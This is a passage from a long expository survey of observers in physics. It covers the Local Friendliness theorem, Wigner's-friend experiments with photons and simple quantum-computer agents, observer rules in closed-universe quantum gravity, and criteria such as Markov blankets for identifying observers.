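- Locality: a free choice in one place doesn't change the probability of an event that no signal from it could reach.

They prove that no physical theory can satisfy all three if someone outside can perform arbitrary quantum operations on an observer.

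Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, use the smallest version, with one friend. Charlie, inside Alice's laboratory, measures one of two entangled particles and gets a result c, which is +1 or −1. With setting 1, Alice opens the laboratory and adopts Charlie's result. With setting 2, Alice reverses Charlie's measurement, which erases the record, and then measures the particle directly. Bob, far away, chooses between two measurements of the other particle. If ⟨A₁B₂⟩ is the average product of their results when Alice uses setting 1 and Bob setting 2, Local Friendliness implies

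S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2

To see why, take only the runs with one particular value of c, and let a, b₁ and b₂ be the averages of A₂, B₁ and B₂ in those runs. Results of ±1 always satisfy AB = |A + B| − 1, so ⟨A₂B₁⟩ is at least |a + b₁| − 1, and ⟨A₂B₂⟩ is at least |a + b₂| − 1. Since A₁ = c,

S ≤ c(b₂ − b₁) + 2 − |a + b₁| − |a + b₂| ≤ 2

The last step holds because |b₁ − b₂| can't exceed |a + b₁| + |a + b₂|. By Absoluteness, c has a value even in runs where Alice erases it. By No-Superdeterminism, how often each value of c occurs doesn't depend on the settings, and by Locality, neither Alice's nor Bob's averages depend on the other's choice. Quantum theory allows S to reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

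These limits are the same as Bell's when each side has two settings. With three, Local Friendliness allows more correlations than Bell's assumptions do, so some experimental results that violate a Bell inequality are compatible with Local Friendliness. Bell's theorem needs a further assumption, for example that hidden variables fix all results in advance. Many physicists respond to Bell's theorem by dropping that assumption and keeping Locality, but the Local Friendliness theorem still applies because it doesn't use that assumption.

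### What each interpretation gives up

The two theorems don't show which assumption is false, and the main interpretations of quantum theory differ on which one to reject. Collapse theories change the equations so that large superpositions break up by themselves. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs, each in its own branch. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them, connecting even distant particles. In relational quantum mechanics, facts hold relative to particular systems. In QBism, a quantum state expresses one agent's expectations about its own future experiences.

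| Interpretation | Frauchiger and Renner's theorem | Local Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | rejects Q | keeps all three assumptions, but denies that anyone can control a real observer as the theorem requires |
| Many worlds | rejects S, and possibly Q or C | rejects Absoluteness |
| Bohmian mechanics | rejects Q if applied to the whole universe, C if applied to subsystems | rejects Locality |
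| Relational | rejects C | rejects Absoluteness |
| QBism | rejects C | rejects Absoluteness |

Most versions of the Copenhagen interpretation also reject C, according to Frauchiger and Renner. Some physicists would rather give up No-Superdeterminism, but Bong and colleagues know of no superdeterministic theory that reproduces all quantum predictions.

Collapse theories are the easiest of these to test, because they predict that the inequality holds for any real observer. The relational and QBist answers address both theorems by making results relative to an observer or agent. The drawback is that two observers may disagree about what happened, and no further fact settles the disagreement.

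### Experiments with photons as friends

In *Experimental test of local observer-independence* (2019), Proietti, Pickston and colleagues tested Brukner's inequality with six photons. One entangled pair supplied the objects. Each "friend" came from another pair, in which one photon interacted with the object and the other stored the object's polarisation. Alice and Bob either read the stored polarisation or measured the object and the memory photon together. The experiment recorded 1,794 events in 360 hours in which all six photons arrived. The measured value of S was 2.416 ± 0.075, more than five standard deviations above the limit of 2 set by Brukner's assumptions.

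Bong and colleagues tested their own inequalities, using a photon's path as the friend. They varied a parameter μ, which is 1 for a pure entangled state and lower for noisier ones. At μ = 0.80, the photons violated a Bell inequality but none of the 932 Local Friendliness inequalities. They first violated one of the latter at μ = 0.87. At the two highest values tested, they also violated a Local Friendliness inequality that is not a Bell inequality. The results confirmed that the two sets of assumptions have different consequences.

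The obvious objection is that a photon is not an observer. *What kind of a friend is Wigner's?* (2019) notes that the first experiment used one-photon states that are only formally associated with friends. *The Completeness of Quantum Mechanics* (2019) quotes the physicist Sean Carroll's reply that a human friend would inevitably interact with the surroundings, whereas two photons becoming entangled is perfectly reversible.

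Proietti and colleagues define an observer as any physical system that can extract information from another by an interaction and store it in a memory. They argue that denying that photons are observers requires new physics, because quantum theory does not distinguish small records from large ones. Their definition is close to Gonda and colleagues' definition of embedded observers, which includes thermometers. But someone can accept Proietti and colleagues' definition for the study of measurement and still doubt that a photon's path is an observed event in the sense of the theorem. As Laux and Cavalcanti put it, every such experiment tests Local Friendliness together with some condition for what counts as an observation. Anyone who rejects the condition can still accept Local Friendliness.

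### A thinking program as the friend

Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel proposed a human-level artificial intelligence, running on a quantum computer, as a friend whose status as an observer would be harder to deny. Alice could either ask the program what it had observed, or reverse the whole computation, including the program's thoughts, and measure the particle directly.

Jones and Müller list the six assumptions of the resulting theorem. Local Agency combines Locality and No-Superdeterminism. Physical Supervenience ties every thought to a physical process in a limited region of space and time. Ego Absolutism holds that my own communicable thoughts are absolutely real, and Friendliness extends this to anyone whose cognitive ability is at least equal to mine. The last two assumptions are technological and hold that a digital computer can run human-level AI and that very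 large, fast quantum computers are possible. Taken together, the six assumptions are incompatible with quantum theory.

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, argues that the proof must also assume that the number of thinking agents stays the same in every phase of the experiment. Kent thinks this number could vary naturally, even in one-world versions of quantum theory. Kent also questions whether human-level ability is the right criterion, since the reasons for trusting the friend's thoughts seem to depend on consciousness. This is a strong objection to Friendliness, because a sceptic about machine consciousness could accept a violation without admitting that anyone had observed anything.

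The experiment would be very hard to carry out. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, estimates that the parties would have to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel that far, so the program would have time to have a thought before any signal could arrive. The study considered the experiment technically feasible within the next few decades, but *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes it as science fiction for the foreseeable future. According to Laux and Cavalcanti, AI has advanced remarkably since the experiment was proposed, but quantum computers are still far from what it requires.

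Laux and Cavalcanti have begun with much simpler agents, which they ran on an IBM quantum processor. Each agent records a result and, in three of the four cases, acts on it.

| Agent | What it does | Amount by which S exceeded 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | sets a switch to match its result | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing | uses its first result to predict a second | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
| Always-3/4 | places the same bet every time | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
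| Betting | uses its first result to choose its stake | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

The theoretical maximum is 0.828. For the guessing and betting agents, the experimenters rotated the spin between two measurements so that the second result would match the first with probability 3/4. The guessing agent was right 71.5 percent of the time. The betting agent had to stake at least its probability of winning, so it staked 1/4 or 3/4 depending on its first result. The experimenters had worked out this policy in advance and built it into the circuit, so the agent calculated nothing during the run.

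The violation shrank as the agents became more complicated. Larger circuits have more noise, which is enough to explain the trend, but the experiment can't rule out that complexity itself had an effect. It also leaves important loopholes open. Alice and Bob were on the same chip, although the longest circuit would have required them to be about 1.8 kilometres apart, and the processor generated their supposedly free choices. Zeng and colleagues had earlier run similar tests using the branch factor, a different measure of how much a friend resembles an observer.

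### Duplicated observers in a classical world

Jones and Müller argue that part of the puzzle has nothing to do with quantum theory. Suppose that someone copies a sleeping person exactly, then wakes one copy in a red room and the other in a blue room. Before the copying, the person asks, "Which colour will I see?" A complete physical description includes one copy who sees red and another who sees blue, but no single event that is "the colour I see". Jones and Müller suggest that beings who reproduced by splitting in two would talk differently about persons. The "my" in Ego Absolutism would be ambiguous for such beings, and it may be ambiguous for us too under the many-worlds interpretation.

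They call the common structure Restriction A, meaning that a physical theory can't always give a joint probabilistic description of what all agents observe. They find it in both no-go theorems, in duplication and in the cosmological puzzle of Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance fluctuation. They compare it with correlation. Popular accounts often mistake correlation for entanglement, but an ordinary pair of gloves is correlated too. Only some correlations are specific to quantum theory, and the same is true of cases of Restriction A. Some of the classical cases would be much easier to set up than the quantum ones, because a program on an ordinary computer is easy to copy.

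The comparison works best for questions about what "I" will observe, which also require a rule for assigning probabilities to copies. It works less well for Local Friendliness, because in the classical case an external observer can list what each copy saw, and both copies can agree that the list is correct. In the quantum case, no such list of absolute results exists if No-Superdeterminism and Locality hold and the inequality fails for real observers.

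## Observers in a universe with no outside

Nobody can describe a whole universe from outside in the way that Wigner can describe his friend's laboratory. If space is finite and has no edge, standard methods in quantum gravity imply that the universe has only one possible state, which would leave nothing in it to observe. Including an observer in the calculation gives the universe more states, whereas in most of physics placing the observer inside the system limits what it can learn.

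### Why a closed universe seems to have one state

A spatially closed universe has a finite volume but no boundary, much as the surface of a sphere has a finite area but no edge. "Closed" here describes the shape of space, but such a universe is also a closed system if nothing exists outside it. Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2025), in *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view*, note that observations don't rule out that we live in a spatially closed universe.

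The Hilbert space of a quantum system contains all its possible states. Its dimension is the largest number of states that one measurement can tell apart with certainty. A single spin has dimension 2, and ten spins have dimension 2¹⁰ = 1,024, enough to store ten bits. A system with dimension 1 has only one state, so it can store no information and every measurement on it has a fixed result.

To count states, physicists calculate overlaps. The overlap ⟨j|i⟩ is 0 if a measurement can perfectly distinguish states i and j, and has size 1 if they are the same state. A path integral calculates it by adding up contributions from every history that leads from i to j. In gravity, the shape of spacetime can vary too, so the gravitational path integral sums over all the spacetimes that could join a starting universe to a final one. Some of these spacetimes have handles, and some have wormholes that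 connect otherwise separate universes. Balasubramanian and Yildirim (2025), in *A Nonperturbative Toolkit for Quantum Gravity*, treat this sum as an approximation to some more detailed theory, because it is not well defined by itself. The sum can also give zero for an overlap but a nonzero value for its square, which they take as a sign that it calculates averages.

Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional model. Each universe contains one particle, whose type, i or j, labels the state. The average overlap is about 1 if the types match and 0 if they don't, as one would expect. The squared overlap requires two copies of the calculation. One copy starts with i and ends with j, and the other starts with j and ends with i. Spacetime can join these four ends in pairs in three ways, and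 a particle's path can connect only ends of the same type:

- Each starting universe joins the final universe in its own copy. This contributes 1 if i and j are the same type, and otherwise 0.
- Each starting universe joins the final universe in the other copy. This always contributes 1, because the types match.
- The starting universes join each other, and so do the final ones. This contributes 1 if i and j are the same type, and otherwise 0.

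For two different types, the average squared overlap is therefore 1, although the average overlap is 0. The calculation of ⟨i|i⟩⟨j|j⟩, the product of the two states' squared lengths, has the same four ends. Since the path integral includes every way of joining them, both calculations give the same answer:

|⟨j|i⟩|² = ⟨i|i⟩⟨j|j⟩

Two vectors satisfy this equation only if they are parallel, which in quantum theory makes them the same state. Harlow and colleagues show that the corresponding equation for any set of states holds exactly, not just on average.

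In a simplified picture, each state corresponds to a single number, +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. The product of two different states' numbers averages 0, but its square is always 1.

Other arguments lead to the same conclusion. According to holography, the fundamental degrees of freedom in quantum gravity are on the boundary of space, and a closed universe has no boundary. *Quantum gravity and the measurement problem in quantum mechanics* (2023) compares energy with electric charge. The total charge in a closed space must be zero, and under general relativity so must the total energy.

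Harlow (2026), in *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state*, lists three possible responses to the arguments that a closed universe has only one state. We may not live in a closed universe, but it would be surprising if our local experience could settle the shape of all of space. The arguments may contain a mistake, but then someone has to find it and explain why it doesn't undermine recent progress on black holes that relies on the same methods. Or the universe does have only one state, and our experience is somehow compatible with this.

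### An observer with a clock

Chandrasekaran, Longo, Penington and Witten had already found that an observer can make a difference, in *An Algebra of Observables for de Sitter Space* (2022). They studied the static patch of de Sitter space, an empty universe whose expansion accelerates. The static patch is the region with which one observer can exchange signals.

In general relativity, time coordinates have no physical meaning of their own, so a measurable quantity must stay the same if everything in the patch shifts in time. "The field at the observer's position when the observer's clock reads 3" meets this condition because the shift moves the clock and the field together, whereas "the field here at 3 o'clock" does not, because nothing in the patch marks that moment. If H is the energy of the fields and q the energy of the clock, the allowed quantities are those that do not change under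 the time shift generated by H + q. Without the clock, only constants would be allowed. *Gravitational algebras and applications to nonequilibrium physics* (2024) notes that in the simplest version the observer is only a clock.

The clock also makes it possible to define entropy. Without gravity, the fields in the patch have no well-defined entropy. With gravity and a clock, they do, apart from an unknown constant that is the same for every state. Apart from that constant, it agrees with an established formula, which in natural units is

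S = A/4G + S(matter)

where A is the area of the horizon and G is Newton's constant. Empty de Sitter space has the highest entropy. *Algebras, Regions, and Observers* (2023) explains that the type of mathematical structure behind this result depends on the clock. A state of maximum entropy exists if the clock's energy has a lower limit, which is true of any realistic clock.

These results hold when gravity is very weak, and they leave out the wormholes that reduce a closed universe to one state.

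### From a clock reading to an experience

Adlam (2024), in *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?*, argues that theories like this also need an explicit model of the observer to be connected to experience. In one example, Carlo Rovelli's pendulum, the theory can predict the pendulum's position when the clock reads 3, but not the position or the clock's reading on its own.

As John Earman argued, a measurement that tests this has to respond directly to the combination of the two instruments' readings. Reading each instrument and comparing the results would not work, because on the usual interpretation neither reading alone is physically real. Adlam therefore separates two problems. The formal problem is to recover ordinary physics from relations of this kind, and the experiential problem is to explain how anyone observes them. Until someone solves the experiential problem, the observations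 that are supposed to support the theory have no clear connection to it.

The relations are timeless, since "the pendulum is at 5 when the clock reads 3" does not become true at 3. Adlam suggests that observers experience themselves as being at a particular time because they are agents who deliberate and act, and doubts that the usual method of describing the world relative to a quantum clock can represent agency. The case for requiring some model of the observer is strong, because every theory must connect with its evidence. It is less clear that the model must include agency, because an instrument that stores each reading with a clock time could supply evidence without deliberating.

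### Requiring the observer to persist

In January 2025, two groups proposed ways to include an observer in the full gravitational path integral. Abdalla and colleagues model the observer as a small quantum system that follows a worldline, or path through spacetime, and has energy levels that can serve as a clock. They require the observer's worldline to connect the starting universe to the final universe in the same copy of the calculation. The paths of other particles can still connect any copies.

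Abdalla and colleagues' rule excludes spacetimes that join the starting universe in one copy to the final universe in the other. They argue that the squared overlap is supposed to represent the probability that an observer and its surroundings go from state i to state j. In the excluded spacetimes, the observer prepared in state i never reaches the measurement. The observer who is measured is a different one, which enters only because the calculation needs a second copy.

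Only the first of the three ways of joining the ends then remains, so the squared overlap of two different states is close to 0 again. More complicated spacetimes add small corrections of about e^(−2S₀), where S₀ is a number that grows as gravity gets weaker. The dimension of the Hilbert space rises from 1 to

d²

where d is exponentially large in 1/G. This figure is for a limited range of energies. Chen (2025), in *Observers seeing gravitational Hilbert spaces*, notes that without such a restriction the dimension is infinite in this two-dimensional model.

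Allowing fewer spacetimes produces more states because the excluded spacetimes were the ones that made different states overlap.

The dimension d² describes everything except the observer and does not depend on the observer's size. But the observer can't learn more bits than its own state can hold, however large d is.

### Copying the observer's record

Harlow and colleagues keep all the spacetimes in the sum but change how the observer enters it. They make three assumptions about the observer. It has about e^(S_Ob) possible states, where S_Ob is its entropy in natural units, and this number limits the precision of its measurements. It has a set of classical record states that its environment does not disturb. It is also entangled with its environment, which therefore carries traces of these records.

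Quantum theory forbids a device that copies every possible state, but it allows one that copies a fixed set of distinguishable states, as the XOR measurement does. Harlow and colleagues therefore copy the observer's record into a second system outside the universe:

|0⟩|a⟩ → |a⟩|a⟩

A closed universe has no outside in which to keep a copy, so the copy is a mathematical way to make the record classical. To the observer, it is one more part of the environment that carries a trace of the record.

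In the simplified picture with random numbers, each state of the matter now corresponds to a list of k numbers, one for each possible record, instead of a single number. To find the overlap of two states, one multiplies their lists entry by entry and averages the products. With one entry, the result is always +1 or −1. With 1,024 entries, which correspond to a ten-bit record, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the typical size of the overlap is about 0.03. The states are almost distinguishable. In the path integral, the average squared overlap is

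δᵢⱼ + 1/k + δᵢⱼ/k

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same type and 0 otherwise, and all k records are equally likely. The spacetimes that cross between copies still contribute, but their contribution is k times smaller. For a human observer, Harlow and colleagues estimate that the errors are around e^(−10²⁴).

A list of k numbers has only k independent directions, so the dimension can't be larger than the number of records. There is also a ceiling of about e^(2S₀), which even a very large observer can't exceed. McBride (2026), in *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity*, summarises the result as

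dimension ≈ min(e^(S_Ob), e^(2S₀))

Harlow and colleagues think it is reasonable for the dimension to depend on the observer. A large enough observer would make a closed universe collapse under gravity, so no observer can be arbitrarily precise. A theory does not have to make predictions that no observer inside the universe could check.

The same method applies to an observer who falls into a black hole that later evaporates, since the interior is then almost a closed universe. The squared errors are about e^(−S_Ob) divided by the number of states the black hole has left. A large black hole has many states, so the observer's size hardly matters, but once the black hole has nearly evaporated, the description works only if it includes the observer.

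### How far the two proposals disagree

Suppose the ceiling e^(2S₀) is 2¹⁰⁰ and, for simplicity, d² is the same number.

| Observer's record | States of the rest of the universe (Abdalla and colleagues) | Dimension (Harlow and colleagues) | Most the observer can learn in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 10 bits |
| 200 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

The proposals agree on how much the observer can learn but disagree about whether states it could never tell apart should count as different. McBride, who includes the observer's own states in Abdalla and colleagues' total (making it 2¹¹⁰ in the first row and 2³⁰⁰ in the second), instead takes the mismatch as a sign of confusion about what the observer is.

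If the observer were infinitely large, 1/k would be zero and Harlow and colleagues' rule would become Abdalla and colleagues' rule. Harlow and colleagues give two reasons not to take that limit. The first is that an infinitely large observer would probably be infinitely heavy, and its gravity would wreck the universe it was observing. The second is that a large observer can study a small one as ordinary matter, and their descriptions should agree up to errors set by the smaller observer's size, but forbidding the crossed spacetimes altogether removes those errors.

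### Do the rules follow from anything?

Chen calls both sets of rules "somewhat ad hoc" because nobody has derived them from first principles, and thinks it is unclear which is better or whether either describes what an observer experiences. Chen's own framework shows what they have in common. The path integral gives one state because it treats the ends of spacetime as an unordered collection. An observer's worldline, an entangled outside system or an edge of space can each keep the two halves of an overlap together, and each provides a reference for defining measurable quantities.

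Harlow also calls both proposals "still rather speculative", but now argues that the rule from 2025 doesn't change the path integral. Something has to create the observer in the calculation, and the rule averages over the internal states in which the observer could be created. Physicists already use a similar average to make sense of black holes at very late times. This makes the rule less arbitrary, although someone still has to choose to average over the observer's states rather than something else. Harlow knows of no similar justification for Abdalla and colleagues' rule.

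Harlow also objects that their rule can leave out the largest contribution. In some universes, including de Sitter space, the most likely way to get from one state to another is for the old universe to disappear and a new one to appear by a random fluctuation, with an observer already in it. No worldline connects the old observer to the new one, so the rule excludes this process. Abdalla and colleagues can reply that they are asking what happens to a particular observer, and that the new one is someone else. But this reply doesn't help if the question is what a typical observer with the same memories should expect to see.

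*Observers and Timekeepers* (2025) treats the observer as ordinary matter that bends spacetime, so the full path integral has no special rule for it. Restrictions apply only when someone asks what the universe is like relative to that observer. These restrictions can be designed in several ways, and Abdalla and colleagues' rule is a special case. *Subregion observer rules from generalized entanglement wedges* (2026) describes another version, from a group in Colorado, which assumes that the observer already belongs to the fundamental description. The map from everyday physics to the fundamental theory therefore leaves the observer unchanged.

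McBride accepts that physicists put the rules in partly by hand. On this view, a closed universe has two incompatible descriptions. One includes an observer and is used for questions about measurements. The other has no observer, and in it the universe has a single state. McBride regards the incompatibility as a feature of quantum gravity, not a gap in our understanding. This view is hard to test because no experiment bears on any of these proposals, and because most of the calculations use a two-dimensional model with a negative cosmological constant, whereas the expansion of our universe suggests a positive one.

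### Entanglement in place of an observer

Some physicists try to get the extra states without adding an observer. *How to have your wormholes and factorize, too* (2026) suggests that additional gravitational degrees of freedom might play the same mathematical role as an observer.

Geng (2026), in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers*, starts from the fact that galaxies in an uneven universe can serve as rods and clocks for locating events in space and time. Geng argues that entanglement can also provide such a reference. In the model, a closed universe is entangled with an external system that has no gravity. The entanglement gives gravitons, the particles of gravity, a mass, and this comes with a new field that can serve as a reference for other quantities. Geng identifies this field with the observer and argues that the clock in de Sitter space and Harlow and colleagues'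 copied record are both simplified versions of it.

If this is right, the "observer" in these calculations only has to provide a reference for everything else, and doesn't have to measure anything or keep a record. But Geng's model relies on a system outside the universe. It explains how a closed universe entangled with something else can have many states, without showing that a universe with nothing outside it would have them.

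## Which part of the model is the observer, and what does it see?

In the quantum gravity calculations, physicists decide which part of the model is the observer and write it in. In nomic toy theory, the modeller chooses both the observer and the manifest variable that serves as the record. The laws of a world don't settle either choice, and a complete physical description doesn't mark any of its parts as the observer. To get from such a description to an observation, someone has to pick out the observer and then say what it experiences.

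### A boundary drawn by hand

*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* defines a minimal observer as a system with a boundary, internal states, inputs, outputs, and rules for changing state and choosing an output. Its outputs must also affect its later inputs. A thermostat qualifies. It switches to the state ON when it reads "cold" and OFF when it reads "hot", and the heater it controls changes the temperature it reads next. According to the paper, an electron does not qualify, because it has no internal mechanism that updates its state in response to measured input.

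A modeller can use this definition to test whether a chosen part of the model is an observer, but not to find one, because the modeller has to supply the boundary. In a cellular automaton, for example, the paper simply designates a block of cells as the observer.

A better criterion should work on a thermostat, a rock and a glider without someone drawing the boundary first. A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Randall Beer, 2014) treats the glider as a very simple organism and divides the events that can happen next to it into those that destroy it and those it survives.

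### Markov blankets

Karl Friston's free energy principle uses statistics to draw the boundary. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, define a thing as whatever has a Markov blanket. This is a set of states b that separates the thing's internal states μ from the external states η, so that

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence.

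Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. The average internal state can therefore represent that distribution, which the principle treats as the thing's belief about its surroundings. If the thing also maintains a steady state away from equilibrium, its internal states change, on average, as if it were updating this belief by Bayesian inference.

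Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers on the principle used different definitions of a blanket. One requires that the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, and another is the equation above. Biehl and colleagues gave counterexamples showing that neither definition implies the other.

The first condition can hold without the second, as in a thermostat with its heater disconnected. Suppose the room changes between cold and hot with probability 0.1 each minute, the sensor is right 90 percent of the time, and the switch's position matches the sensor's reading from a minute earlier. The room affects the switch only through the sensor. But when the sensor reads "cold", the probability that the room is cold is 98 percent if the switch is also at "cold" and 66 percent if it is at "hot".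 The switch adds information about the room because its position depends on an earlier reading.

Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the central lemma of the free energy principle, as Friston stated it in 2013. They found another gap in the argument that internal states encode correct beliefs. That conclusion holds only if the mismatch between the attributed belief and the correct distribution is zero, but it follows from the argument at most that the mismatch stays constant as the internal and active states vary. They did not rule out that someone could repair the theory.

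In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept that the two conditions are independent in general. They restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both, and acknowledge that early papers did not make this explicit. They call it unremarkable that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large, and relate it to the difference between exact and approximate inference. The restriction deals with the counterexamples to the definitions, but it leaves open which real systems have a blanket. It also seems generous to call something approximate inference when its error can be arbitrarily large.

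*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tested the statistical condition on simulated chemical spots that copy themselves. Accounting for the flow of chemicals across a spot's boundary removed about 38 percent of the linear dependence between inside and outside, but it increased the apparent dependence in a check that included nonlinear dependence. Accounting for chemical concentrations at the boundary removed only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence. A thick band around the spot works better, but diffusion produces such bands around any region, so having one does not distinguish an organism.

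The same problem arises in the Game of Life. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so the only outside cells that affect a region's next state are those in the one-cell-thick ring around it. This holds whether the region contains a glider or is empty.

The glider's ring also has to move with it. The principle long had difficulty with moving boundaries, such as those of flames and organisms. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets that change over time, and argues that many criticisms arose from the earlier focus on static ones. This helps with gliders but doesn't distinguish observers from other things. Friston and colleagues apply the principle to "anything that exists", which includes rocks. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency that also uses Markov blankets, explicitly denies that having one makes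 a system alive or an agent.

### Reading a physical state as a belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, take the boundary as given and ask when a system's states can count as beliefs. An interpretation map assigns each state y of a machine a probability distribution over something hidden. Suppose the hidden variable h never changes, and an input s takes the machine from state y to state y′. The map is consistent if

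P_y(h) P(s | h) = P_y(s) P_y′(h)

where P_y is the belief assigned to state y. This is Bayes' theorem, with the machine's next state standing for the updated belief. The condition depends only on the machine and the model attributed to it, so a machine can have consistent beliefs that are wrong about the world.

One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a machine that stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. Its state can be interpreted as a belief about whether a coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time, with state 0 standing for even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and each tail halves them, so state 3 stands for odds of 8 to 1. An equally consistent interpretation uses biases of three quarters and one quarter, with state 3 standing for odds of 27 to 1. They point out that the machine's dynamics alone can't determine which interpretation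 is correct.

Some machines have only trivial interpretations, in which every state stands for the same belief. A machine with finitely many states is one of these if every state can follow every other after any input, however rarely. Applied strictly, this condition rules out nontrivial interpretations of real thermostats, because thermal noise could flip the switch at any time. Real devices would need an approximate version of the condition, which Virgo and colleagues expect to exist but have not worked out.

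*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems that act. An observer first chooses a good set of joint states of the system and its environment that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the dynamics never leave. If one exists, each state of the system can stand for the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the regulating set. The paper proves that these beliefs update consistently and always imply that the goal is met.

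Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 21 degrees or below and off at 22 or above, and success means staying between 19 and 25. One regulating set pairs "on" with 19 to 21 degrees and "off" with 22 to 25, so "on" stands for the belief that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. A larger regulating set pairs "on" with 19 to 24, because a heater that is on at 24 degrees warms the room to 25 and then switches off. "On" then stands for the less precise belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, so the thermostat's belief depends on which regulating set we choose.

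The theorem also covers a rock used as a doorstop. The rock has only one state, so any belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this interpretation as valid but trivial. If success means continuing to exist, a glider has a less trivial interpretation, in which each of its phases can stand for the belief that nothing nearby will destroy it.

An outside observer has to choose the boundary, the goal and the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the beliefs belong to this observer as much as to the system. This makes the method a poor way to find observers in a world that does not already have one. The outside observer's choices are not arbitrary, though, because the system's dynamics determine which interpretations are consistent.

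### Information that helps a system survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) offer a criterion that doesn't need an outside observer to choose a goal. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that causally helps it continue to exist. They measure continued existence by a viability function, usually the negative of the entropy of the system's state. Entropy can serve this purpose because a living body has far fewer possible states than its remains do.

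The value of the information is how much worse the system survives when its correlation with the environment is scrambled. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an organism has one bit of information about where it is. With this bit, the organism always survives in a single state, so its entropy is 0. Without it, the organism dies half the time, ending up in one of 1,024 equally likely decayed states. Its entropy is then 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits, so the one bit of information is worth 6 bits of viability.

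A rock scores very low because it lasts about as long after scrambling. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say the same is true of a hurricane. A thermostat in a living room should also score low, because it would survive a cold room. It would score higher if it controlled the heater that kept its own battery from freezing. The criterion therefore measures whether information matters to a system's survival, not whether the system observes anything.

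A glider in an otherwise empty grid has no information about its surroundings, since there is nothing to be uncertain about. But if each glider in a larger world started out heading away from the nearest obstacle, scrambling the directions would destroy some of the gliders. The match between direction and obstacle therefore counts as semantic information, even though no glider sensed an obstacle. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish information that a system has at the start from information it acquires later, and only the second kind resembles observation.

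| System | Markov blanket | Interpretation as beliefs | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | depends on which variables one chooses | several, if noise is ignored | low, unless its survival depends on its readings |
| Rock | allowed by the definition | trivial | very low |
| Glider | a moving ring, but empty patches have rings too | possible if survival is the goal | depends on how gliders and obstacles are arranged |

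None of these criteria identifies observers on its own. Gonda and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an embedded observer as any physical system whose record someone has specified. This definition is enough to derive limits on what a given observer can learn, but not to count the observers in a world. Virgo and colleagues suggest that studying every possible boundary and goal, or scoring them numerically, might remove the outside observer's choices.

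### Can an observer find the boundaries of things?

Scoring every boundary requires a complete description of the world, which an embedded observer doesn't have. Fields argues that such an observer can't tell by observation where the things it observes begin and end. In this model, the rest of the world is a black box. The observer sends it finite strings of bits and gets finite strings back, and the list of these exchanges is all it can know about the box without making assumptions.

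Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp switches between on and off each time the observer presses the button. The box might contain one device with two states, or two devices that take turns controlling the lamp. Both produce the same list of observations, so the observer can't tell which is inside. Opening the box doesn't remove the problem, because the observer finds only smaller components whose insides are also hidden. Fields gives the example of opening a laptop and finding sealed parts.

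Fields goes further and argues that finite observations can identify only superpositions of the possible objects, so that even a classical world requires the quantum formalism. This step is less convincing, because ordinary probabilities seem enough to express uncertainty about which objects are in the box. But even if we accept only the more modest conclusion, an observer can use the criteria above to test a boundary it has assumed, but it can't prove from its records that the boundary is the right one.

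### Two copies of one observer

Even if the description marked every observer, none of them could learn from it what to expect, as in Jones and Müller's example of the duplicated sleeper. Suppose two such copies, with the same memories, are awake in rooms that look the same. At noon, a green lamp will light up in the first room and a red lamp in the second.

A bridge rule has to fill this gap, for example by giving each copy a weight. If both copies have equal weight, the probability of seeing green is 1/2. Another rule gives more weight to copies that are easier to locate, halving the weight for every extra bit needed to specify where a copy is. If this takes 10 bits for the first copy and 12 for the second, the weights are in the ratio

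2⁻¹⁰ : 2⁻¹² = 4 : 1

so the probability of green is 4/5. The two predictions differ although they agree on every physical fact.

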